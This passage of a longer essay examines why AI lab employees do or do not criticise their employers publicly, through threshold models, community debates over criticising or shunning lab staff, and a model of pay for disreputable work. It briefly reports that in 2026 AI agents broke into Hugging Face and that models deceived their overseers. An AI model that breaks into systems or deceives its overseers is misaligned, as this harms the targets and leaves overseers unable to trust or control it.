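He may also have exchanged one set of social influences for another. Some of the people he talked to after leaving worked for Anthropic's competitors and had their own reasons to want him to think better of those companies. Zarkesh acknowledges that OpenAI may favour safety proposals that suit its competitive position. His letter is good evidence that a person's views can change a lot when they are around different people, but it doesn't show which views are more accurate.

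### Ten employees who wait for one another

Whether a person with doubts speaks up may depend on how many others already have. Sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives each member of a crowd a threshold, the number of people who must act before that person will. Its main example is a riot, but the model works just as well for criticism.

Suppose ten employees at a lab all think it is moving recklessly fast. The first will say so publicly whatever anyone else does, so her threshold is 0. Ben, the pretraining researcher whose friend Ana was wondering whether to confront him, will speak once one colleague has. A third needs two colleagues to have spoken, a fourth needs three, and so on up to the last, who needs all nine others. The first employee speaks, so Ben does too. That is enough for the third, and eventually all ten have spoken.

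Now suppose that Ben has just bought a house and wants two colleagues to speak up before he risks his job. The first employee still speaks, but nobody is willing to be second. The other nine stay silent, although eight of them are as willing to speak as before and the average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

A frightening incident could reverse this. If it lowers everybody's threshold by one, except for the first employee's, which is already 0, then all ten speak again:

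| Situation | Thresholds | Number who speak |
|---|---|---|
| Ben needs one colleague | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| Ben needs two colleagues | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| After the incident | 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 10 |

An outsider would probably think that most people at the first lab were in revolt and that everyone at the second was content except for one crank. Granovetter warned against the same mistake with riots, that of inferring what a crowd is like from what it did.

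The first speaker matters most. If she had turned down the job, the other nine would have stayed silent even with Ben's original threshold. Labs may well be short of people like her, because someone willing to criticise the company alone is also likely to leave it or never join.

Granovetter also considered what happens if people give more weight to friends than to strangers. If the first speaker is a close friend of Ben's and he counts her as two people, he speaks despite the house, and everyone else follows. Friendships inside a lab could therefore help criticism spread, even if friendships between its staff and outsiders hold criticism back.

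In a real lab, people don't know one another's thresholds and may not know their own. Many also think the company is doing the right thing, and wouldn't say otherwise however many of their colleagues spoke out. A cascade also doesn't show that the critics are right, since people can follow one another into a mistaken opinion.

### How large a minority has to be

In Granovetter's model, one person can start a change that reaches everybody. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Damon Centola and colleagues tested how large a determined minority had to be to overturn an established habit. They put 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, paired participants saw a picture of a face and each suggested a name for it. They earned money if the names matched, and each group soon settled on one name.

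The researchers then brought in people who had secretly agreed to always use an alternative name, whatever their partners did. These people made up roughly 15% to 35% of a group. Minorities of less than 25% failed to change the convention, while those of about 25% or more won over most or all of the others. In one case, a single extra person made the difference between failure and success.

The experiment doesn't show that a quarter of a lab's staff could change its culture. Nobody in the experiment cared what the face was called, but lab employees have strong opinions about their work. Participants earned money by agreeing with whoever they met next, whereas an engineer who agrees with a critic may annoy her manager. The committed minority in the experiment also couldn't be fired. In the researchers' simulations, the tipping point was higher when people remembered more previous rounds.

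Jasmine Wang guesses that far fewer than a quarter of staff at the leading labs signed the petition to pace AI development, even though signing something once is much easier than repeating an unpopular opinion in every conversation.

### The proposal that safety researchers take a public stance

In September 2025, Ishual and Bagiński tried to get more lab employees to speak first. Their LessWrong post, *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, was addressed to people who had joined a lab to make AI safer, but who thought the race between the labs was unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or disempowerment and would prefer a ban on the systems the labs were racing to build. They wanted these people to say so publicly while keeping their jobs. They also wanted anyone with influence inside a lab to press it to allow such statements without retaliation, and to tell the public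 if it refused. They asked the rest of the community to praise those who spoke out and be deeply sceptical of those who joined a lab without doing so.

Ishual and Bagiński compared the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Unless the hunters know the others want the stag, they will all go after rabbits. Similarly, a researcher who would prefer a ban may settle for small safety improvements at her own company because she doesn't expect anyone to support a ban. If many researchers said what they wanted, politicians and other researchers could see that cooperation was possible.

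Ishual also described a conversation typical of several with friends at labs. The friend refuses to call for an international agreement, saying first that he would lose face with his colleagues, then that he might get fired. Ishual feels betrayed, and complains that the friend is much more willing to accommodate his colleagues than to accommodate Ishual. The friend suggests talking about it again in a few months. He sees his colleagues every day, and they would rather he didn't speak out, so their disapproval is probably harder for him to face than Ishual's.

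Several lab employees replied with the kind of statement the proposal asked for. One, who did capabilities work at Anthropic, called the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless and said that a decades-long moratorium would be a substantial improvement. This person often said such things at work and didn't find that it hurt them much, though they doubted this was true at other labs. They would probably quit if they thought a large share of people elsewhere felt the same, but they didn't think so.

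This employee was describing a threshold that depended on the opinions of strangers at competing companies. If people at OpenAI felt the same way and were also waiting for others, they could all have kept building more powerful models, each thinking that the others were determined to race.

Other employees disagreed with the proposal. One at OpenAI opposed a pause, felt good about making models more capable, and thought there was only a tiny chance that superintelligence would kill or disempower humanity in the next few decades. But this person would support banning dangerous kinds of superintelligence in advance.

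#### What employers tolerate

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind gave the most detailed account of what employees can say. The researcher didn't expect a lab to fire anyone for their beliefs, because that would create a martyr, but said that labs control who appears in the media. Employees can talk to journalists or go on podcasts if their lab trusts them not to cause embarrassing headlines, and communications departments often want to edit the recording. An employee who called the AI race insane on a podcast would probably lose permission to do more, and one who repeatedly ignored instructions on prominent podcasts might be fired.

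The researcher thought that most companies behave like this and that it is weak evidence of how seriously a lab takes safety. For the same reason, listeners shouldn't assume an employee on a podcast is saying everything they think. The researcher admitted that their own recent podcast appearance might lead people to some wrong conclusions, and thought this was a real harm but that the benefits outweighed it.

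A critic who had written a book arguing for a halt replied that if a lab wouldn't let researchers say even in passing that they wished the world would stop, their work there was helping the company look responsible. The critic thought they should consider quitting and saying why.

#### Where employees' influence comes from

The DeepMind researcher also doubted that public statements would do much good. Many groups hold power in a big company, including the engineers who train the models, the security and policy teams, and the executives who make the largest decisions. A safety researcher can persuade some of these people in private. If safety staff cause trouble in the press, executives may come to see all of them as radicals. The researcher recommended that anyone who wanted to change a lab's culture circulate a memo or speak up in the company's busiest internal channels.

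A former employee of both OpenAI and DeepMind once shared this view but abandoned it. They came to think that most people worry about a company's image only because everyone else seems to, so quiet influence leaves the taboo in place and may strengthen it. At OpenAI, the former employee had felt a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, even during a period when they hardly cared whether they left. Daniel Kokotajlo also describes struggling for courage there.

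Another commenter wanted evidence that a few brave people could shift opinion. Politicians had become more willing to discuss AI risk after ChatGPT came out, but that could be because they saw what the technology could do. A further worry was that a norm of speaking out would eventually pressure people to make statements more extreme than their real views.

The DeepMind researcher said it would be a shock if more than 50 lab employees were ever willing to call for all the labs, including their own, to shut down. About a year later, well over a thousand people signed the petition to pace AI development. Pacing is a much milder request than a shutdown, so the prediction may still be right, but far more employees had become willing to sign public criticism of the race.

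### After Jacob Coxon resigned

Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 looks like an early version of what happened that autumn. Sharma, who led a safety team there, resigned with a public letter about pressure "to set aside what matters most", as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, he writes that he was surprised by how widely people shared the letter and by the invitations to appear on podcasts and news programmes.

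Later that month, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter supporting Anthropic against pressure from the US Department of War. They wrote that the department's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026), and that they wanted to create shared understanding. They were trying to prevent pluralistic ignorance. But supporting a rival company against the government is easier than criticising your own employer, and neither event seems to have led to widespread criticism of that kind.

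Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in early September. According to Alberto in *The Singularity Paradox*, he had never before spoken publicly about his fears. In his post, he accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". His former colleagues reacted in a group chat, according to a New York Times report republished by The Irish Times. "It's what we've all been saying," one wrote. Another wrote approvingly that "Jacob took the group chat public".

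The same day, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, posted that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that week that AI companies needed to slow down. On Friday Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would "kill us all". Six of the people the New York Times interviewed said employees had also gone directly to executives to ask for a pause.

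Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which began as an informal project to create stronger safeguards and help workers hold their companies to their safety promises. She told people who were considering quitting to also think about how they could use their leverage if they stayed. An organisation like this could help with the problem in Granovetter's model, where people wait for others to go first, by letting employees act together. Fortune (2026) reported that some staff were also asking former colleagues to consider whether they still wanted to work on a technology that could cause a catastrophe.

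### Why people spoke in September

The speed of the response fits the threshold model. One person spoke, and others at his company and its rivals followed within days, although many had held the same opinions for much longer. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which lobbies for AI regulation, told the New York Times that people had been very scared of seeming too alarmist, and called what was happening "a bit of a dam break". After years of campaigning, he may be quick to see such a change, but the messages from Coxon's colleagues support his account.

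Pluralistic ignorance explains less, because the people in the group chat already knew that the others were worried. Some employees joked that they had lost count of the chats and open letters they had joined. They may have misjudged what colleagues outside those chats thought, but they seem mainly to have lacked someone willing to say publicly what they were telling one another.

Some of those who spoke may not have needed an example to follow. A commenter in the 2025 debate had already cited Hubinger as someone who could apparently say such things and keep working at Anthropic. If so, his threshold was already close to 0, and Coxon mainly gave him a larger audience.

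The incidents of that summer also mattered. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and many agreed that AI was advancing too fast. Coxon said that incidents like this had increased his concern, though he described his decision as mostly gradual and emotional until "eventually it kind of snapped". Olson points out in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* that Anthropic's leaders had been known for years to fear that AI could destroy civilisation. The new developments were that models had hacked into other systems and deceived the people overseeing them, and that the public was growing more sceptical.

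But the July incident seems to have led mainly to private meetings, and most of the public statements came only after Coxon's post in September. This fits the idea that the incident lowered people's thresholds for speaking out and Coxon then gave them someone to follow. It would also explain why Sharma's resignation in February had less effect, although the two cases differ in other ways. Sharma wrote about values and integrity, while Coxon had helped to build the models and said bluntly that they might kill everyone.

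Executives changed their tone too late to have prompted the first statements. Altman told OpenAI's staff that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On Saturday Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis soon backed the idea. Coxon, Hubinger and Kirsch had spoken by then. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki may have been earlier, since Fortune reported the day after Coxon's post that he favoured both a voluntary slowdown and binding rules.

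The executives probably made it easier for others to speak later. From that Saturday on, an employee who called for a slowdown was agreeing with the head of the company, which takes much less courage than contradicting him. The number who have called for one since is therefore a poor guide to how many would criticise their employer over something its leaders still defend.

To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know who was willing to speak in July and what was stopping them. The New York Times talked to a dozen employees, who were presumably more willing to talk than most. Less than a month after Coxon's post, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been openly critical. Whatever its reasons, people like them tend to have low thresholds for speaking out, and their more cautious colleagues may have been waiting for them to speak first.

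## Whether to criticise individual employees or only their companies

Nearly all the published criticism of the labs is about companies and their leaders, and some people in the community think it should stay that way. Eevee (2023) argued for this on the EA Forum in *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*. At a Bay Area party during an EA conference, Eevee had overheard someone joke that a friend who worked at a lab was "selling out" and making human extinction more likely. Eevee thought the joke was mostly harmless but wanted to stop the attitude behind it from spreading. Eevee wrote that people could criticise organisations but should leave other members' career choices alone unless those members asked for feedback.

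Eevee gave three reasons against criticising individual employees. Outsiders rarely know why someone took a job, people dislike unsolicited advice, and setting lab staff against "true" AI safety people would divide a community that doesn't yet know which strategy will work.

The post ended with a score of −4, while the most popular reply, which disagreed with it, reached +60. Part of the hostility came from a misunderstanding. Eevee had written about "AI capabilities" people, and many readers took the post as a defence of those who make models more powerful. Eevee crossed out the phrase and explained that the post was about safety staff at the labs. One reader then withdrew a downvote but still disagreed. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, thought the wording was only part of the problem, because Eevee's arguments would protect people in all sorts of harmful jobs. Eevee agreed that the arguments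 covered a wide range of careers.

### Motives that outsiders can't see

Someone might join a lab for the pay, because they believe in the company's plan, or because they expect their own work to help even if the company does harm. Eevee argued that people who don't know an employee well can't tell how the employee weighed these reasons, and should ask instead of judging.

One commenter agreed with Eevee's title and thought it quite plausible that effective altruists at labs do a lot of good, but rejected this argument for it. The commenter argued that a good salary doesn't excuse doing great harm to humanity, and that most people would tell a friend not to drive drunk even if the friend might have a secret justification. Kaufman asked Eevee to imagine that he planned to breed chickens that needed less feed, so that more people could afford meat, or to engineer bird flu to spread between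 mammals, so that others could prepare vaccines. He thought Eevee would be right to try to talk him out of either plan.

These examples show that private motives don't exempt a job from criticism, but not that working at OpenAI is comparable to drunk driving. Everybody already agrees that drunk driving is dangerous, while people in AI safety disagree about whether some jobs at labs make a catastrophe more or less likely.

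Caleb Parikh, posting as calebp, later made a better version of Eevee's point. In a reply to Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that career decisions depend on things observers know little about, such as how well someone fits into a team, how motivated they are and where the job might lead. These affect how much good the person will do, so an outsider who ignores them may misjudge that as well as the person's character. Parikh still thought that many people who could join Anthropic could do something more ambitious, which he could say without knowing each person's circumstances.

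Oliver Habryka of LessWrong, who wrote the popular reply to Eevee, argued that most of a person's effect on the world comes through their career, so a movement devoted to doing good should care about it. When he hears that someone works on capabilities, he assumes they are probably doing great harm, and he thinks it makes sense to act on that despite the uncertainty. He respects them less, and unless there is a very good reason, he doesn't want them to be members of the community in good standing. He also wants critics to talk to the person honestly, without being unpleasant or implying that everyone else agrees.

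Another reader thought this was too harsh because capabilities work might turn out to be good. Habryka replied that almost everyone he knew in the field now wanted AI to slow down at least a little. That is some evidence, but someone who openly respects capabilities researchers less may not know many of them well. A third reader wrote that the exchange had made them seriously wonder for the first time whether EA was like a sect.

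### What an employee loses when friends keep quiet

Eevee had received a lot of unsolicited advice and found it grating. People had told Eevee several times to work on AI safety, even after Eevee started a job in technology for charitable giving. At another party, somebody berated Eevee for saying "I work on AI", before Eevee could explain that the work wasn't cutting-edge. Eevee suggested asking permission before giving feedback, or describing what had worked for you instead of telling others what to do. The commenter who had brought up drunk driving pointed out that the second approach would mean telling a friend that avoiding OpenAI works well for you because you would rather not end the world.

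A commenter called levin thought critics should ask how to express a concern so that the other person will listen, rather than whether it is polite to express it. If you keep quiet, your friend doesn't learn that you think their work is harmful, or that you and others may be judging them for it. If they are acting in good faith, they would want to know both. Knowing about the judgement may matter more to them, because people can stop trusting someone or recommending them for jobs without giving them a chance to reply.

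Critics who don't criticise individuals also lose a way to tell whether those people are acting in good faith. In levin's view, you find this out by politely telling somebody that their work seems harmful and seeing whether their answer makes sense. This is a reasonable test, but it favours people who are good at arguing. The Anthropic researcher whom Lovkush met at a party didn't want to go over the standard positions again, and might have failed the test because they were bored, even if they were acting in good faith.

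Sometimes it is enough to ask an employee questions rather than criticise them. Søren Elverlin met a developer from Anthropic at an EA conference party and asked how likely he thought an AI catastrophe was. The developer said 50%, and that he worked on capabilities. When Elverlin politely asked for his views on AI safety, the developer didn't seem to have thought about it much. This was only one conversation, but it gives some support to Eevee's advice to be curious, since Elverlin learned all this without accusing anyone.

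levin also brought up the fraud at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed four months earlier. Under Eevee's norm, people with suspicions about FTX would not have confronted its staff or formed judgements about them, and would have gone on trusting both the staff and the company. But the fraud was a secret that most FTX employees apparently didn't know, so a worried friend would usually have heard a sincere denial. The main risks of building advanced AI are no secret, and the heads of the labs discuss them in public. A conversation with a lab employee is therefore less likely to uncover hidden wrongdoing than to reveal how the employee justifies a risk that everyone knows about.

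### Whether criticism divides a shared cause

Eevee wanted people to be kind and cooperative towards everyone who is trying in good faith to reduce the risks of AI. levin replied that much of the evidence of good faith comes from what people do, including the jobs they take. So you can't exempt somebody's career from scrutiny when deciding whether they mean well.

Neither of them had much evidence about how divisive such criticism is. Zarkesh later worried that Anthropic's distrust was turning potential partners into enemies, which gives Eevee's view some support. Critics outside the labs could do the same by distrusting everyone inside them.

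In the comments, Eevee retreated to a narrower position. It was fair to tell a safety researcher at a lab that their approach wouldn't work, or that they should consider moving elsewhere to avoid doing accidental harm, but unacceptable to say that their choice of employer proved they weren't serious about safety. levin asked how this differed from criticising them, and there is no good answer. But the narrower norm is much easier to defend, because it lets people say what they think of someone's work and only rules out guessing what that person cares about from where they work.

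### The case for working at a lab

The most careful defence of taking such a job is Carlsmith's post, published in November 2025 as he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. He thought his new task, helping to write Claude's guiding instructions, suited his background and would become more important as AI models grew more powerful. After years of writing about the labs from a distance, he also wanted to see how they worked and whether his ideas about alignment were practical. He acknowledged the objection that the greatest danger comes from models that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much.

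Carlsmith thought that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. A leading lab can set an example for the industry, study the most advanced models, publish evidence of frightening behaviour and support regulation. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. In his footnotes, he added that anyone who imagines this should also consider what the company's staff would be doing instead. He was wary of any argument that relied on Anthropic doing the right thing even if that crippled its business.

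But he didn't think his decision depended on whether the company was good for the world. He knew people at institutions he considered much more likely to be harmful, and thought they were right to work there. As a first approximation, he wrote, new employees strengthen whatever their institution is already doing. Someone who joins a harmful company should therefore expect to do harm, unless their own work does enough to counteract it. Even then, he accepted that taking the job could be wrong for other reasons.

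Carlsmith also wrote that the technology had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, that Anthropic itself might cause this, and that everyone who works there should face that. Greg Colbourn, a commenter, said the post read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic. He accused Carlsmith of contorting his reasoning to defend a job that he knew, deep down, was "unconscionable". The philosopher Richard Chappell replied that Carlsmith simply disagreed with Colbourn about which arguments were stronger.

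Colbourn complained that Carlsmith had ignored the option of opposing the labs, for instance by lobbying for an international treaty. That isn't quite fair, because Carlsmith had discussed whether people should work on restraining AI from outside the companies, and concluded that the world also needs to learn how to make advanced AI safe. But he declined to explain how he had compared the job with his own alternatives, which is probably what a critic would most want to know.

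When Colbourn counted the votes, his comment had 16 disagreeing and 3 agreeing, while Carlsmith's post had 6 disagreeing and 3 agreeing. Another commenter pointed out that readers could easily disagree with both, because Colbourn had also implied that Carlsmith was rationalising an immoral decision. The numbers are tiny, but they fit the idea that people object more to an attack on someone's conscience than to criticism of a career choice.

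Parikh listed more general benefits in April 2025. Safety-minded employees can do well-funded research, learn from the best people in the field, influence their colleagues, warn governments and donate their salaries. They can also affect how a company uses its most powerful models, and may be able to steer the company at a critical moment. He didn't claim that these benefits always outweigh the drawbacks. Some are also harder to obtain than they sound. Labs may keep their most sensitive information from junior staff, and an employee who warns a government about their employer is unlikely to get a second chance.

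80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) is the best-known advice on taking such a job, and its answer is "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours became more cautious in 2024 because the events of the previous year had made it more concerned about these jobs (Koehler, 2024). It now considers some roles in safety research, security and policy to be among the best jobs for reducing the risks of AI. It recommends avoiding most other roles, including sales and human resources, unless you trust the company enough to feel "awesome" about helping it succeed.

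80,000 Hours rejects the common excuse that someone else would do the job anyway. A company that picks you probably expects you to do the job better than the runner-up, so if the work is harmful, you may do more harm than they would. The article discloses that Holden Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder. But 80,000 Hours also tells people to avoid most jobs at Anthropic, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to please the company.

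### Whether the job silences people

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US thinks all of this misses the main harm. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025), she argued that lab jobs keep effective altruists from speaking out about the dangers of AI. By her account, some people have signed agreements, but the jobs also silence many who have never worked at a lab, because they hope to be hired, want to cooperate with people at the labs, or trust their friends' view that the labs are good.

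She had supported placing safety-minded people at OpenAI in 2016, when it was small enough for them to shape its culture. She thought this stopped working around the release of ChatGPT, when the companies had a valuable product and a race to win. When a commenter asked what would happen if all the effective altruists at the labs quit, she said she expected almost nothing to change at the companies, but thought the AI safety movement would become clearer and more effective.

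Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, agreed that the labs could have this effect, but thought it was a bigger problem for people who want jobs in AI policy. He also thought it was a reason for some, but not all, effective altruists to keep their distance from the labs. Working at a lab can give people expertise, and others take a warning more seriously when it comes from someone who has seen the technology up close. Jacob Coxon's resignation supports both commenters' points. His years at OpenAI and Anthropic are part of why so many people listened, but he didn't speak publicly about his fears until he left.

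Carlsmith tried to protect himself by agreeing terms with Anthropic in advance. The company has to approve what he publishes about his work there. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps the communications staff informally updated. He expected some informal pressure, and said that no longer being able to write what he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. But he didn't consider it his duty to speak out whenever he disagreed with the company. He also accepted that having so many safety-minded people at Anthropic may make others less willing to criticise it.

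His post was frank about Anthropic and called its past use of secret non-disparagement agreements bad. But he wrote it before he started work there, so we can't tell from it how the job affected his frankness. When someone asked why he hadn't signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, he replied that he was still thinking about its requirement for strong public support. That is a good reason, and several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the statement. But an outsider couldn't tell whether that was his reason or whether he was reluctant to upset his new colleagues.

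Better evidence comes from people already working at labs. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* reports that OpenAI employees raised concerns about the company's political activities, publicly and privately, and that OpenAI responded with clarifications and commitments. Together with the many employees who called for a slowdown in late 2026, this shows that lab jobs don't silence everyone. Elmore could still be right about most people, including those who only hope to work at a lab, because nobody knows how many would have spoken up if they worked elsewhere.

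A commenter on Elmore's post suspected that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, which can't be true of everyone. They wondered whether lab employees could protect themselves by living well below their means, keeping friends outside the company and announcing in advance what would make them quit. 80,000 Hours gives similar advice. Its founder, Ben Todd, said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* in May 2026 that people should question their motives when they conclude that the best way to help the world is to join a famous company that pays very well. He recommended having close friends who will call you out, but said most friends won't.

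This advice is hard to reconcile with Eevee's original norm. 80,000 Hours thinks that some people should work at the labs partly because it expects them to notice if the work becomes harmful, and it relies on their friends to help them notice. If people criticised an employee's choices only when asked, the community would lose much of that protection just as more of its members were joining the labs.

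### Four questions that people run together

People who argue about lab employees often mix up four questions: whether the company does more harm than good, whether a particular role does, whether the person in that role is to blame, and whether it is useful to tell them so. The answers can differ even for the same employee.

An employee can reduce harm even if her company causes harm overall. Suppose Mei is a safety researcher who tests new models for deception at a lab with 5,000 employees, and the lab does 5,000 units of harm, measured as added risk of catastrophe. That is an average of 1 unit per employee. Mei's tests do 0.5 units of harm by helping the lab sell its models, but they prevent 2 units by catching dangerous behaviour. If nobody equally good would have taken her job, she prevents 1.5 units overall.

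It is harder to say whether Mei is doing anything wrong. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* advises against most jobs that directly cause serious harm, even for the sake of a greater good. It suggests that benefits about 100 times greater than the harm could outweigh ordinary moral objections, and that two to five times may be enough when the harm is a side effect. The benefits of Mei's work are four times the harm, which is a side effect, so her job seems acceptable by that standard. But the guide also says that when the benefits are less than 100 times the harm, it is probably best to refuse if the people harmed haven't consented, and nobody has asked the public whether it consents to the risks of advanced AI. The guide therefore gives reasons both for and against doing her job, though few people would blame Mei if she had thought about this carefully.

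A friend who persuaded her to quit would make the world slightly more dangerous. Asking her whether the lab acts on her results would be more useful.

Now suppose her manager moves her to a project that makes the models better at following customers' instructions. The new work does 1.5 units of harm and prevents 0.5, so her role is now as harmful as the average one. Her job title and desk are the same, and she hasn't noticed the change. She is hardly to blame, but this is when she most needs a friend to point this out. A year later she knows, but she stays because her shares are worth a lot of money. She is now to blame, but telling her again may achieve nothing.

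| Mei's situation | Is the company harmful? | Is her role harmful? | Is she to blame? | Is it useful to tell her to leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She tests models for deception | Yes | No | Probably not | No |
| She has moved and hasn't noticed | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| She knows and stays for the money | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not |

Several of the arguments above jump from one of these questions to another. Eevee argued that outsiders should keep quiet because they can't see an employee's motives. But you can tell Mei that her new project worries you without knowing whether she is to blame for it. Colbourn went from the dangers of Anthropic to Carlsmith's guilty conscience. Knowing a friend's character, as in Ben's case, helps mainly with the question of blame.

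Criticism of a company also reaches the people who work there. If Mei's friend publishes an article arguing that nobody should build these models, Mei can work out what it implies about her job. She may even find the article harder to take than a conversation, where she could explain that she tests for deception. Criticising a company is nearly the same as criticising its chief executive, since the company's decisions are largely the chief executive's own.

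### When the safety label misleads

Eevee's revised norm protects safety staff, so its effect depends on who counts as safety staff. Eevee thought that people who work on safety at a lab have probably already considered the obvious objections. Habryka disagreed, because a company can easily call a job "safety" when its main purpose is to make money. His examples were work on AI bias and on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that Christiano, Amodei and Leike helped to develop in 2017. He accepted that such work might help a little with safety, but thought it had mainly made the labs billions of dollars. He argued that if labs could hire effective altruists for capabilities work just by renaming it, the movement would probably make the world worse. He therefore thinks less of someone who does capabilities work and calls it safety than of someone who does the same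 work openly.

80,000 Hours agrees that RLHF made models easier to control and probably sped up the field. It guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk overall, but says people disagree strongly about which research does. It has also heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety roles to try out for other roles instead. Someone in that position could easily end up like Mei after her transfer, clearly remembering why they applied but doing a job that no longer fits that reason.

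Some critics object to safety research at labs even when it is accurately labelled. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn them into products, and that research on dangerous capabilities can give others ideas for building them. If this is right, an employee who moves from capabilities to safety within the same lab is still open to criticism.

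Todd replies that a world where AI advances quickly without any safety research also looks frightening. He accepts that safety work sometimes speeds up AI, but thinks the benefits are usually worth it, unless controlling advanced AI turns out to be impossible. Carlsmith thinks parts of the community have been too purist about this in the past, though he sees arguments on both sides.

A critic can't decide whom to spare by job title alone. It would be better to ask researchers what they are working on this month, whether people outside the company can use the results, and whether their employer would still want the work if it delayed a product. Employees may not be allowed to answer all of these questions, but most could say whether the answers have changed since they took the job.

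## Whether shaming and cutting ties work

When Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US replied on Twitter with one word, "Sellout", and dismissed his long explanation as "grade A cope". Elmore wants people who take jobs at AI labs to lose respect and friends, whereas Eevee had wanted people to leave one another's careers alone.

She gave her reasons in 2026 to Liron Shapira, a podcaster who belongs to PauseAI US, in Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. Carlsmith had listed the arguments against joining Anthropic, then joined anyway, and she could not stand seeing people congratulate him. She thought he had let himself be weak because nobody was going to punish him. She also thought hiring someone so well liked had reassured Anthropic's other employees that they had made the right choice.

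Elmore has cut her own ties too. In her EA Forum post, she ruled out friendships with lab employees and refused to go to parties where she had to be nice to them. She said they could still contact her to "spill dirt" or get help leaving. One reader replied that they had given PauseAI $30,000, partly because of her earlier posts, and that she was wrong to write off people like them. Another cited a survey of forum users in which 39% wanted either to pause AI now or never to build human-level AI, while only 5% wanted to speed it up. A third thought that she might be right and that fear of social consequences was the main reason more people didn't openly oppose lab jobs.

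Elmore's reply calling Carlsmith a sellout didn't stop him, but it made at least one bystander reconsider. A writer who covers AI safety research had felt that Carlsmith deserved some understanding, and the reply made the writer wonder whether that was too forgiving.

Shapira told Elmore that he often found some truth in her attacks, but he objected when she guessed at people's motives, as when she claimed to know which lab a new OpenAI employee had really wanted to join. He also asked whether she was sparing him because they had known each other for years. She said she might be, which would mean that even the person who has gone furthest in cutting ties goes easier on a friend.

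### Shame first, then a way back

A commenter on an essay by Nate Soares proposed a fuller version of the idea. Soares, who wrote a bestselling book with Eliezer Yudkowsky arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, had urged people to voice their worries about AI with more courage. The commenter wanted them to condemn the people building it as well. The commenter argued that parents would denounce anyone they believed was endangering their children, so critics who warn of extinction but stay friendly with lab staff don't seem to mean it. The commenter thought these critics stayed on good terms with the staff because they were friends, housemates and old classmates.

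The commenter wanted the community to shun lab employees, including those in safety roles, as "traitors to our species". After a few months of shame and despair, these employees would get a chance to redeem themselves by blowing the whistle on their former employers and joining the fight against superintelligence.

One person replied that the work was evil but that not everyone doing it was, and that calling people evil makes it harder for them to change their minds gradually. The commenter answered that a decade of polite persuasion had failed while salaries kept rising, and that critics should polarise people while they still had some leverage. Another participant had protested outside the labs and wanted jobs there to carry a stigma, but was afraid of wrongly calling someone evil, because an apology wouldn't undo the damage. They asked for a guide to taking a firm moral stand without immediately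 ending all your friendships.

An alignment researcher at OpenAI, one of the people the plan was meant to deter, replied that they doubted the plan would work. People in the thread had brought up the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, and the researcher, much of whose extended family had died in the Holocaust, said the thread made them not want to talk to those involved. The researcher later toned the reply down. According to another participant, it had originally said that being shunned by people who made such comparisons would be "a nice bonus".

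### What stigma has to achieve

Shunning people who work at AI labs only hurts them if they value your friendship. To keep them away from the labs, it has to hurt enough to outweigh what the job offers. Even then, AI development carries on as before with different people unless the lab is unable to replace them or unwilling to lose them.

Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, use a simple model of such decisions. A worker takes a job if

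w − c − a × m ≥ u

where w is the wage, c is the effort the job takes, m is how immoral people think the work is, a is how much this worker minds doing such work, and u is the value of the worker's best alternative. Critics can try to raise m. For someone who doesn't mind at all, a is 0 and raising m makes no difference.

Imagine a lab has $2 million to spend on researchers, and ten equally good candidates would each accept $400,000 if nobody disapproved. The lab hires five. Critics then make the job shameful, and most candidates want extra pay to make up for it. The first wants nothing extra, the second wants $20,000, the third $40,000, and so on up to $180,000 for the tenth. If the lab pays everyone the same, it now needs to offer $480,000 to attract five people, which would cost $2.4 million. On its old budget it can afford only four, at $460,000 each.

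The critics have cut the lab's research staff from five to four, which is a success. But the four who took the job care least about what the critics think, and three of them earn more than the minimum they would have accepted. If an investor gives the lab another $400,000, it can hire five researchers again.

### Higher pay for disreputable work

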